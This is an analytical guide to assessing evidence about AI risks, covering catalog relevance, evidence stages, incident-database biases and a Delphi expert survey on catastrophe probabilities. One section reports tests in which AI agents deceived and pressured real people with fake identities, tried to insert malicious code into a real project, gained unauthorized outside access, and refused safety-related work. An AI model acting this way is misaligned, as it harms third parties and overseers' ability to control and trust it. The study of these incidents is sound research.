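Partly relevant evidence is often the easiest to handle, because the assessor can limit the finding to the group the sources cover. Indirect evidence needs an argument for why the case studied is similar to the one being assessed. For example, social media feeds and chatbots both affect what people read, but a chatbot also writes the text in a private conversation, so a result about one might not apply to the other. If a source's relevance is unclear, its examples may show which systems the author had in mind.

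Concerns about relevance depend on whether the studies match the context, not on how many there are, so a single matching study raises none. In a hypothetical example from Noyes and colleagues, six studies support a finding that staff in African public hospitals force women into medically assisted births. In one version, the concerns are serious, largely because five of the six report what professionals or fathers thought the women had experienced.

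Some evidence about children and AI has the same weakness. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyzes 1,331 incidents involving children, and every account comes from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. These accounts could support findings about what adults have reported, but they are poor evidence of how children experience chatbots.

Noyes and colleagues wrote their guidance for reviewers who rate findings against their own review question. They had not yet developed guidance for applying another team's review to a new context, which every user of a catalog does. The editor should therefore state her context next to the rating, so that a colleague in another country or industry doesn't copy the rating unchanged.

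### What the repository's selection rules leave out

Slattery and colleagues included only documents in English, because they lacked the resources to find and translate others. They also excluded frameworks about a single location or industry, so a framework on AI in Brazilian elections or in newsrooms would be ineligible. Both rules make sense for a general catalog, but they remove the documents most relevant to many of its users. The compilers may not have applied the second rule strictly, since their list includes a paper on public administration and another on Chinese language models.

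The authors also come from a few countries. Of the 65 documents in the March 2025 version, 18 had a corresponding author in the United States, 11 in the United Kingdom, 9 in China and 8 in Germany, together 71% of the total. Slattery and colleagues list only one Latin American country, Brazil, and no African countries. An author's address doesn't determine where the evidence comes from, because a team in London could study chatbot users in Nairobi. But most frameworks contain arguments rather than data about a particular population, so the address may be the only clue to which societies the authors had in mind.

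The kind of AI a document covers is often a bigger problem. Slattery and colleagues found that 26 of the 65 documents (40%) did not explicitly define it. Another 28 were about large language models, generative AI or general-purpose AI, and four were about artificial general intelligence. The 28 are probably relevant to a finding about today's chatbots, the four are indirect evidence at best, and the relevance of the 26 is unclear until someone reads them.

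The levels below adapt the examples that Noyes and colleagues give. Like the earlier rules for coherence and adequacy, they are untested.

| Concerns | Relevance |
|---|---|
| None or very minor | The sources match the context in every respect that could change the finding |
| Minor | A few sources differ from the context or omit a detail, but the others support the same finding |
| Moderate | About half the sources are indirect, partial or unclear on something that probably matters |
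| Serious | Nearly all the sources are about other systems or populations, or only outsiders describe the experience in question |

Suppose the editor's company publishes in Portuguese for readers in Brazil. All ten of her documents are in English, and some are about AI in general. Her finding explains how personalized misinformation affects people's view of the world, and that effect could well depend on the language they read and what other news they can get. She would record at least moderate concerns, and serious ones if none of the documents covers readers outside the United States and Europe.

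### Four stages of evidence

AI systems change quickly, so a relevance rating can go out of date within months. The evidence stage helps by recording how far the evidence for a claim has progressed and when it reached that point.

| Stage | What someone has done | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Argued | Given reasons why the harm could occur | Whether it ever does |
| Shown in a test | Produced the behavior or the harm under controlled conditions | Whether it happens in ordinary use |
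| Observed in an incident | Documented at least one real case | How common it is |
| Measured at scale | Estimated how often it happens among a known number of people or uses | Whether the rate holds for newer systems and other places |

The stage applies to a claim as worded, since two claims about the same risk can be at different stages. A careless experiment still puts a claim at the test stage, because the stage doesn't rate quality. The experiment's flaws count under methodological limitations. Claims don't always pass through the stages in order. For example, a fall in wages might appear in national statistics before anyone has documented a worker whose pay fell because of AI.

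The stages also give "speculative" an exact meaning. A claim is speculative if all its support is at the argued stage. Uuk and colleagues instead applied the word to studies that failed one of their criteria, but neither usage means "unlikely".

People also say there is "no evidence" for a risk in three quite different situations:

- Nobody has looked. The editor's filter bubble claim may belong here. A researcher could test it now by giving some readers personalized AI-written news, giving others the same news without personalization, and comparing what they believe and choose to read afterwards.
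- Nobody can look yet. The system may not exist, the test may be too dangerous to run, or researchers may have no accepted way to measure the outcome. The claim that AI systems can suffer has the last of these problems.
- Somebody looked and didn't find it. This is evidence against the claim, and how much it counts depends on how thorough the search was.

If nobody has looked for the evidence, the obvious response is to commission a study. When a study isn't possible yet, the assessor should write down what would make it possible, such as a safe way to run the test, and check again once that is available.

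### Comparing developers, researchers and incidents

One way to check a catalog is to compare it with reported incidents. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) does this and adds a third source, the risks that developers describe in model cards. A model card is a document accompanying an AI model that explains what the model does and where it fails.

Researchers collected 461,181 model cards, as of July 2024, from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 64,116 had a section related to risk, and most of those sections contained only the site's default template. After removing copies, the researchers had 2,672 cards with their own text about risks. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to extract the risks, then merged duplicates to produce a catalog of 2,863 risks.

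They then sorted three collections into the MIT repository's seven domains: the developers' risks, 967 risks from an early version of the repository, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

| Domain | Developers | MIT repository | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | About 40%, together with system safety | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | See above | 24% |
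| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers mostly wrote about faults they could find in the model itself, such as biased output or poor performance on long texts, and rarely mentioned effects on society. Researchers gave much more space to jobs, inequality, the environment and human agency, which seldom appear in incident reports. Rao and colleagues regard this as foresight, since such harms develop slowly and are hard to trace. But they call misuse and misinformation a blind spot for both groups, because these make up a larger share of incidents than of predicted risks.

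The blind spot is less certain than it sounds, because a catalog of risks is supposed to list each kind of harm once, while an incident database lists each event. If criminals commit a thousand frauds with cloned voices, the database should have a thousand entries and an ideal catalog should have one. Fraud and manipulation would then make up a larger share of incidents than of risks, even if every researcher was worried about them. The share of frameworks that mention fraud would be a better test of whether researchers had overlooked it. In the March 2025 version of the repository, 40% of frameworks mentioned it.

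The coding could also explain part of the gap. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the incidents but kept the MIT team's own codes for the repository. When they tried GPT-4o on the repository as a check, its codes matched the MIT team's 83% of the time. The most common mismatches were risks that GPT-4o placed under misuse (32) or misinformation (26). Rao and colleagues argue that many of these risks fit both GPT-4o's category and the MIT team's. Even so, if GPT-4o was also biased toward those two domains when it sorted the incidents, it would have made them look more common there.

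For the developers' column in this comparison, Rao and colleagues counted all 37,401 mentions of risks in the model cards, including copies. The cards with original text contained only 3,588 distinct mentions, so about nine in ten were repeats. The column therefore reflects which model cards people copied most, as well as what developers think.

### Why incident databases are not a neutral yardstick

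Rao and colleagues acknowledge that media coverage may bias the incident database. That bias is serious enough that when a catalog doesn't match an incident database, either could be wrong.

The databases depend heavily on the news. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that journalists favor surprising or controversial events, and that people submit only a very small fraction of the reported cases to the AI Incident Database. Nearly all of those submissions come from English-language media. Famous companies and English-speaking countries get more attention. In another public database, AIAAIC, 46.9% of the incidents were in the United States and 5.9% in China, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. So the editor in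 Brazil can't conclude much from finding few Brazilian cases.

Slow harms are even harder to find in incident databases. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li and colleagues' analysis of 499 incidents, drew on two databases that define an incident as a single event, and one of them requires the event to be sudden. These definitions would cover an image generator copying an artist's painting but not a gradual fall in what people will pay artists, although that fall could harm far more of them. Children's growing dependence on chatbots also rarely produces a reportable event, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* points out.

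Some harms are missing from incident data because they aren't possible yet or because nobody recognizes them. In the comparison by Rao and colleagues, fraud and manipulation made up 15% of incidents, and disinformation and surveillance another 7%. Almost no incidents involved cyberattacks and weapons, the remaining subdomain of misuse, although 57% of the documents in the March 2025 repository mention them. AI may have contributed to few such attacks by January 2025. Victims may also have been unable to tell whether an attacker had used AI, or may have kept quiet about the attack.

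Changes in incident counts over time are no easier to interpret. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that can raise the number of recorded incidents: people report a larger share of them, more people use AI, or each use becomes more harmful. If reports double while use triples, and people report the same share of cases, harm per use has fallen by a third. But that share may rise or fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes insurance for AI agents, notes that public interest in AI encourages reporting, while familiarity makes each failure less newsworthy. It suggests that underreporting is probably the larger effect.

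Mengesha and colleagues propose a rule that any assessor could adopt. An analyst should decline to give a figure, and record that as the result, if plausible estimates of a harm differ by a factor of more than 100 or experts can't agree on a range. For most AI risks, an incident database gives only a minimum count, so a claim supported only by such a database hasn't reached the stage of measurement at scale.

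### Risks that have changed stage

Catalog entries keep the wording of their source frameworks, so they don't change when new evidence appears. An assessor has to search for later tests and incidents, which make a large difference to the assessment of at least two risks.

The repository's subdomain on AI systems that pursue their own goals includes deception. When Uuk and colleagues reviewed the research on systems available up to mid-2025, the evidence for strategic deception came from tests, often in artificial settings. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.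 In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI says this kind of deception was "largely theoretical" until recently. An actual incident now supports the claim that an AI agent can, without being told to, deceive real people to finish a task.

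Nobody has yet measured whether AI agents often do this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, but 21% is not a rate for ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards that the public versions have, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the model to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left material online that later agents found and used.

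It was also unclear whether the model knew that its targets were real. AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in simulated versions of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published in October, reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of a simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, but it was most pronounced in Mythos 5. These results make it harder to dismiss the July incident as a simple misunderstanding, although they also come from tests.

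Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online by mistake. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe. This gives some idea of how unusual such cases are, but four in 481 million isn't a meaningful rate, since most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar. An earlier, smaller search had also missed one of the four cases.

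**Harm to people who confide in chatbots.** In 2022, Weidinger's team listed overreliance on human-like AI among the risks they anticipated but had not observed. News reports and lawsuits have since described people, often teenagers, who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

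Of the 12 entries for 2025, six describe individual people, three report safety tests, and three combine many cases, including one that draws on an OpenAI statement about its users. The total in the database rose from two to six if an analyst counts the individual cases, but from two to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025 if the analyst uses the estimated number of conversations behind all the entries.

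The claim that chatbots have responded dangerously to people in crisis is thus at the incident stage, and tests support it. The lawsuits allege that those responses contributed to particular deaths, which an assessor should rate as a separate claim. Nobody can yet tell from these counts whether the danger per conversation is rising, because chatbot use has also grown.

**Sabotage of safety research.** Evidence can also weaken a claim, though clear examples are scarce. One worry is that AI systems with goals of their own would secretly undermine research meant to make them safer. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four advanced models as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab and found no confirmed case of sabotage. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to do safety-related work, but an open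 refusal is much easier to notice than sabotage.

This counts against the claim that such models routinely sabotage safety research. It is much weaker evidence about rare sabotage, or about models that AISI didn't test. The conduct in July of Mythos 5, a newer model from the same company, shows how quickly a reassuring result can become indirect evidence. An assessor should record "tested and not found" with the names of the models and the date, and lower the relevance rating when people start using different models.

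Catalogs may never include reassuring results of this kind. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's version history, published in December 2025, lists frameworks and risk categories added at each update, but no removals. A risk could therefore stay in the repository with its original description even after later tests had made it less plausible.

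## Judging what an expert panel agreed on

The MIT repository lacks severity ratings, but the June 2026 expert survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, provides them. On average, its 272 panelists gave 18 of the 24 subdomains at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. An assessor can check that result using the same four components as for a catalog entry, although the evidence is people's judgments instead of documents.

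### How a Delphi study works

The survey was a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts answers the same questions several times. After each round, the organizers show everyone the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and each expert can change their answers. Researchers have used the method since at least 1963, mostly on questions where data are scarce.

Anonymity should stop panelists from deferring to a famous or forceful colleague. Repeated rounds should remove disagreements that are only misunderstandings. If one expert thinks "loss of privacy" includes government surveillance and another doesn't, they can learn this from each other's comments and interpret the question the same way in the next round. In theory, any disagreement left after the last round is a real difference of opinion.

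### Design and results

Panelists needed at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The survey team ran the three rounds online in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all of them.

Panelists said which of the 24 risks they had expertise in and rated only those. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The team defined the levels for ten types of harm, three of which appear below.

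| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
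| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Panelists did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments take no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual were:

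| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations | People claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% | 68 |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% | 80 |
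| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% | 71 |

Five risks stayed above 10% even with pragmatic mitigations: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

The panel also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it. Panelists considered AI users and the affected public the most vulnerable. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Among 14 sectors of the economy, they rated information, finance and national security as the most exposed.

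### Recruitment, feedback and consensus rules

The team invited 826 people from its own database or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. That response rate isn't unusually low, since AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives 15% for its own 2023 survey of AI researchers and 4% for a larger survey by another group.

A low response rate matters if the people who answer are more worried than those who don't. Suppose the 163 who answered gave a risk a 21% chance of catastrophe on average, and the 663 who didn't would have said 8%. The average for everyone invited would be just under 11%. Up to 109 more panelists came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form, and nobody knows how many others saw the form and ignored it. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more concerned than other experts.

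The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and reviewed its design. According to the paper, the bank didn't influence the data or their interpretation, but two of the 188 authors list it as their employer. This is a minor concern, since a bank has no obvious interest in making most of these risks look large or small.

Between rounds, panelists saw charts of the group's ratings, the written comments, and a summary of those comments. In the example that the team published, on AI systems pursuing their own goals, the summary is labeled as written by an AI model. It condenses 12 comments, although 125 panelists claimed expertise in that risk. One panelist quoted a line from the summary to argue with it, so the model's choice of what to include affected the discussion. Panelists could also read the original comments, and the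 team says it checked all AI-assisted material. An assessor should still compare a few summaries with the comments behind them, because a slanted summary could have influenced everyone who read it.

In the second and third rounds, the form already contained each panelist's earlier answers. This saved time, but someone who clicked through without thinking looks the same in the data as someone who reconsidered and kept their answers.

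For vulnerability and responsibility, the team also defined consensus among panelists. At least 90% of them had to answer within one point of the median, and a minimum share had to choose the median itself. That share is more than 60% in the main text and more than 50% in the supplement, while several figure captions mention only the 90% requirement. If 55 of 100 experts answered "highly vulnerable" and 40 others were one step away, the panel would have reached consensus under the supplement's rule but not the main text's.

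The second requirement is also easier to meet at the ends of the scale. If the median is 5 out of 5, at least about half the experts must have answered 5, but a median of 3 doesn't require that many 3s. This may partly explain why panelists reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings and only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. The 90% requirement is harder to meet at the ends, though, because only two answers, 4 and 5, are within a point of 5, compared with three answers for a median of 3.

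### What the panelists had in mind

The team didn't apply a consensus rule to severity, because panelists spread points across possible answers instead of choosing one. That was reasonable, but it means the finding that 18 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe is based on averages, not on agreement among the panelists. The team reports that experts disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were.

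A reader can estimate how sharply. The 95% interval around an average depends on how many people answered and how far apart their answers were, so it is possible to work backward:

Standard deviation ≈ (width of the interval / 3.92) × √(number of experts)

For cyberattacks and weapons, this is (12.4 / 3.92) × √84, or about 29 percentage points, if everyone who claimed expertise gave a rating. A chance can't be less than zero, so a spread of 29 points around an average of 21% suggests that many panelists gave low figures and a few gave very high ones. For example, if three-quarters of them said 4% and the rest said 72%, the average would be 21% and the spread about 29 points, even though nobody answered close to 21%.

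Some of this disagreement probably comes from the definition of "catastrophic". According to MIT FutureTech, the group that ran the survey, panelists who thought a risk could cause several types of harm had to use the highest level that applied. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic without killing anyone. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) left this out when it reported that the experts saw a 20% chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". A panelist who expected AI-assisted hackers to cause $100 billion in losses but no deaths would have raised that figure just as much as one who expected a million deaths.

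The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the others. The team first set it at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because estimates already put the damage from some risks above the lower figure. Spread over five years, $100 billion is only $20 billion a year, and one panelist wrote that the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks "already far exceeds" this. If so, catastrophe was close to certain, and most of the other panelists must have doubted the estimate or understood the question differently. Another panelist calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would be catastrophic by this definition, even in a flourishing society. The same panelist asked where to put losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, which the scale had left out.

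It also wasn't clear what panelists should compare the harm with. One asked whether to count all harm involving an AI system or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. Criminals, for example, would commit fraud even without AI. Vasco Grilo raised a related question in a comment on *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a forum post in which Slattery (2026) announced the results. Grilo wondered whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all causes instead of only AI. If not, experts might just be associating AI with dangers that already existed.

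The categories also overlap. The supplement says the team adopted the repository's 24 subdomains partly because their designers meant them to be mutually exclusive. But a footnote in the main text says that Slattery and colleagues put each risk in the most relevant subdomain and did not treat the subdomains as mutually exclusive. Its example is an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, which could belong under either "dangerous capabilities" or "cyberattacks and weapons".

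Other risks cause harms that are listed separately. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Slattery calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Suppose a company rushes out an unsafe model, no regulator stops it, and criminals use it to shut down several countries' power grids. Panelists could count this one disaster under four risks: competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and cyberattacks and weapons.

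The panelists differed in how they rated risks that cause harm through other risks. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it causes other harms. Another gave lack of transparency a very low rating because its consequences belong under other risks. Either approach is reasonable, but it doesn't make sense to average ratings that used different approaches.

Treating overlapping risks as independent can greatly overstate the chance of a catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or 85%, if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they overlapped completely. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against combining the figures.

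The panelists ranked the risks differently when asked about concern instead of severity. All 272 could name up to three risks that concerned them most, including ones outside their expertise. Cyberattacks and weapons came first, but only 26.8% of panelists named that category. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th by concern but 20th by severity. The team suggests that panelists were responding to well-publicized risks outside their fields, or that they cared about things the severity scale didn't measure. The second explanation seems plausible for overreliance, since a gradual loss of judgment or friendships is hard to express in deaths or dollars.

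### How many experts, and which ones

Each of the 24 risks was rated by only some of the 272 experts, from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The team considered ten ratings per risk enough for stable results.

In a panel of 34, one person's estimate can move a risk across the threshold if its average is close. Environmental harm averaged 12% with mitigations, making it one of five risks still above 10%. If one panelist's estimate had been 68 percentage points lower, the average would have been 10%.

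Panelists also judged their own expertise. On average, each claimed expertise in eight or nine of the 24 risks. Some people work across many areas, but joining the panel required experience with AI risk in general, not knowledge of each subject. A malware specialist could rate "cyberattacks and weapons" without knowing much about biological weapons, even though catastrophic outcomes in that category may depend on biology.

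The written reasons add some depth, but the supplement prints only three to five comments per risk. One comment about AI tools for criminals appears under three risks, so an assessor should count it only once.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 79% of the 211 panelists whose region the team knew were from Europe or North America. If the other 61 panelists all lived elsewhere, the share would be 61%. Those 211 included three people from Latin America and the Caribbean and two from Africa. For the editor in Brazil, this imbalance is a bigger problem for the ratings of vulnerability than for those of, say, dangerous capabilities, because the public's exposure depends on local laws, media and public services.

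Only nine panelists were known to work for a frontier AI company. This limits one kind of bias but also means few of the panelists could have known about unreleased systems. All the panelists gave their final answers by November 2025, before the July 2026 tests in which Claude Mythos 5 deceived real people to finish a task. Their ratings of dangerous capabilities and of AI systems pursuing their own goals are now partly out of date.

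The ratings of AI welfare have a worse problem, because none of the ten types of harm covered harm to an AI system. The team told panelists to adjust the human rights scale instead, which many found difficult. The team left AI welfare out of its main charts and warned readers not to take the low ratings as a sign that the risk is unimportant, but still included it in the statement that all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

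### Whether the ranking holds up

The scores of the top five risks differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale. False information would have tied for first place if every panelist who rated it had moved five of their 100 points up one level.

A gap that small could easily come from who rated each risk. Suppose there were only two kinds of panelist, pessimists who rated every risk 4 and optimists who rated every risk 3. A risk rated by a group with 49% pessimists would average 3.49, and one rated by a group with 44% would average 3.44. Those scores would be as far apart as first and fifth place in the real ranking, even though no panelist saw any difference between the two risks.

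The groups probably did differ in this way, because people tend to study the risks that worry them. The team accepts that panelists may have been more concerned about their own fields. The data are public, so an assessor could reduce the problem by comparing two risks using only the ratings of people who rated both.

The order also depends on the measure. Ranked by chance of catastrophe, false information drops out of the top five, at 12.8%, below AI systems pursuing their own goals (about 17%) and governance failure (about 14%). The interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so it may not even belong among the 18 risks at or above 10%. Risks that averaged between 10% and 12.8% are even less certain to belong there, unless their panelists agreed more closely.

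The panel's estimated chance of catastrophe was almost nine percentage points higher for dangerous capabilities than for false information. Treating the experts who rated each risk as separate samples gives a rough interval of 2 to 15 points for the difference. Chance alone probably doesn't explain it, but it could still arise if the experts who rated dangerous capabilities were more pessimistic in general. An assessor could reasonably put both dangerous capabilities and the category of cyberattacks and weapons in a higher band than false information, without ranking the risks within each band.

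The same panelists rated both scenarios, which makes the comparison stronger. Their average severity ratings were lower with mitigations for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points, and the statistical tests leave little doubt that they expected less harm in that scenario. They may have had different mitigations in mind, though, because the team kept the description short to avoid steering them. Panelists believe sensible measures would help, but the team didn't ask which measures would work.

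### Why agreement after feedback isn't independent confirmation

If 84 experts each investigated a question separately and reached the same answer, their agreement would be strong evidence. In a Delphi study, the experts see one another's answers before giving their final ones, so part of their agreement may come from the procedure.

Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, an average of 20%. The organizers show them this average, and each moves halfway toward it, to 12.5%, 12.5%, 15%, 20% and 40%. The average is still 20%, but the answers are now half as far apart. An interval calculated from them would be half as wide, so the result looks more precise even though nobody has learned anything about AI.

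Experts can also change their minds for good reasons. One panelist raised the rating for education's vulnerability to multi-agent risks from "minimally" to "highly" after reading other people's comments, explaining that students, teachers and administrators all use AI tools that could pass on each other's errors. If the comments supplied facts that this panelist had overlooked, the second rating is better than the first, but it isn't independent support for the view in those comments. Other panelists read the feedback and kept their ratings. One still rated governments "minimally responsible" for fraud, reasoning that a judge isn't responsible for the crimes that come to court.

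Even the first-round answers weren't fully independent, because panelists all worked from the repository's definitions and many had probably read the same papers and news stories. For 84 experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, the formula for the effective number of sources gives about three. The published intervals reflect how much the average might change with different panelists, but not how far the whole field could be wrong.

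An assessor using agreement as evidence should start with the first round, then look at who moved, in which direction, and what reasons they gave. Movement toward the average without a reason adds no support. The supplement labels its example of severity feedback "Round 3" and its example for vulnerability "Rounds 2 and 3", so panelists may have seen the group's severity ratings only once. If so, the feedback had less chance to pull those ratings together. The assessor should also check the earlier answers of the 58 people who didn't complete all three rounds, because a panel can appear to converge when dissenters leave.

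### What the results can support

The survey team anticipated many of these criticisms. They chose specialists over generalist forecasters because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists often lack. They say the probabilities summarize expert beliefs and are not real-world frequencies. They also describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk above or below it. Slattery told Burnham that the risks are "the things that experts think are worth paying attention to now".

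*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* isn't always so careful in presenting the results. It argues that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks. That argument works only if 10% is a sound estimate of the danger, not just a convenient threshold for comparing opinions. A regulator could still decide that so much expert concern justifies action, without relying on 10% as a sound estimate.

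On its website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* has a heading stating that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability, and only the text below mentions that this is the experts' judgment. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* describes its bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", but panelists assigned points to levels rather than choosing one. A figure of 21% is the average share of points they gave to catastrophe, and a reader could easily think it means that 79% of them ruled catastrophe out.

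The level of concern therefore depends on whether a finding is about the panel, about experts in general, or about the world:

| Finding | Methodological limitations | Coherence | Adequacy | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The panelists on average gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe | None or very minor | Minor: panelists read "catastrophic" differently | None or very minor | None or very minor |
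| AI risk specialists worldwide hold developers and governments chiefly responsible | Moderate: many people declined or nominated themselves | Minor: some panelists disagreed about what responsibility means | None or very minor | Moderate: few known panelists from Africa, Asia or Latin America |
| Each of the 18 risks has at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 | Serious: self-selection could move several risks below 10% | Serious: the risks overlap and panelists applied different thresholds | Moderate: some groups were small, and opinions were the only data | Moderate: the ratings predate the newest systems |

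The first finding is useful even though it covers only the panel. Before this survey, nobody knew how a large group of AI risk specialists would rate all 24 subdomains on one scale. The survey also shows where they disagree and why, which a catalog can't do.

When panelists named their top concerns, 21.6% included the editor's risk, which tied it for fourth place. If they had each picked three risks at random, about 12.5% would have included it. She can write in her register that about a fifth of the specialists surveyed in late 2025 considered it a top concern. She can't use the panel to support her claim that personalized AI misinformation creates filter bubbles, because the definition the team gave panelists already stated that it does.

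## Judging whether experts' probabilities are accurate

On average, the Delphi panelists gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Regulators and companies want to use that figure now rather than wait until 2030 to check it. In the meantime, an assessor can look at how accurate experts' earlier probabilities were.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives each of 100 events a 30% chance is well calibrated if about 30 of them happen. A single forecast of 30% can't be well or badly calibrated.

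A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. Anna gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Ben gives 60% on five of the days, including all three wet ones, and 0% on the other five. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts help people decide when to carry an umbrella.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each forecast's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

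- Anna: (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21
- Ben: (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² + 5 × 0²) / 10 = 0.12

Neither measure works well for rare events. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 21.5% chance over five years, another gives it 1%, and nothing happens. Their Brier scores are 0.046 and 0.0001, so the second expert looks hundreds of times better. But both experts thought it most likely that nothing would happen, with probabilities of 78.5% and 99%. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favor the second by only about 1.3 to 1 (0.99 / 0.785).

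Favoring the second expert by 10 to 1 would take ten independent forecasts like these, all without a catastrophe. If the five-year periods ran back to back, that would take 50 years. Telling an expert who says 1% from one who says 0.1% with the same confidence would take 255 forecasts without a catastrophe. A single catastrophe would favor the first expert by more than 20 to 1, but by then it would be too late to act on the forecast.

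The Delphi study asked about 24 risks at once, but the risks overlap too much to count as 24 independent forecasts, which limits how much faster they let anyone judge the experts' accuracy. Researchers therefore test people on questions that will be answered sooner and hope that their accuracy carries over.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to do this for global catastrophes ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for it. According to Williams, 80 were experts in relevant fields and 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting competitions. Hadshar reverses the two numbers, but that can't be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI catastrophe.

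Participants forecast alone, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and revised their numbers. The organizers paid for accuracy on questions about dates up to 2030. Some outcomes would not be known until 2100, so for dates after 2030 the organizers rewarded participants for correctly predicting each other's forecasts, a method known as reciprocal scoring.

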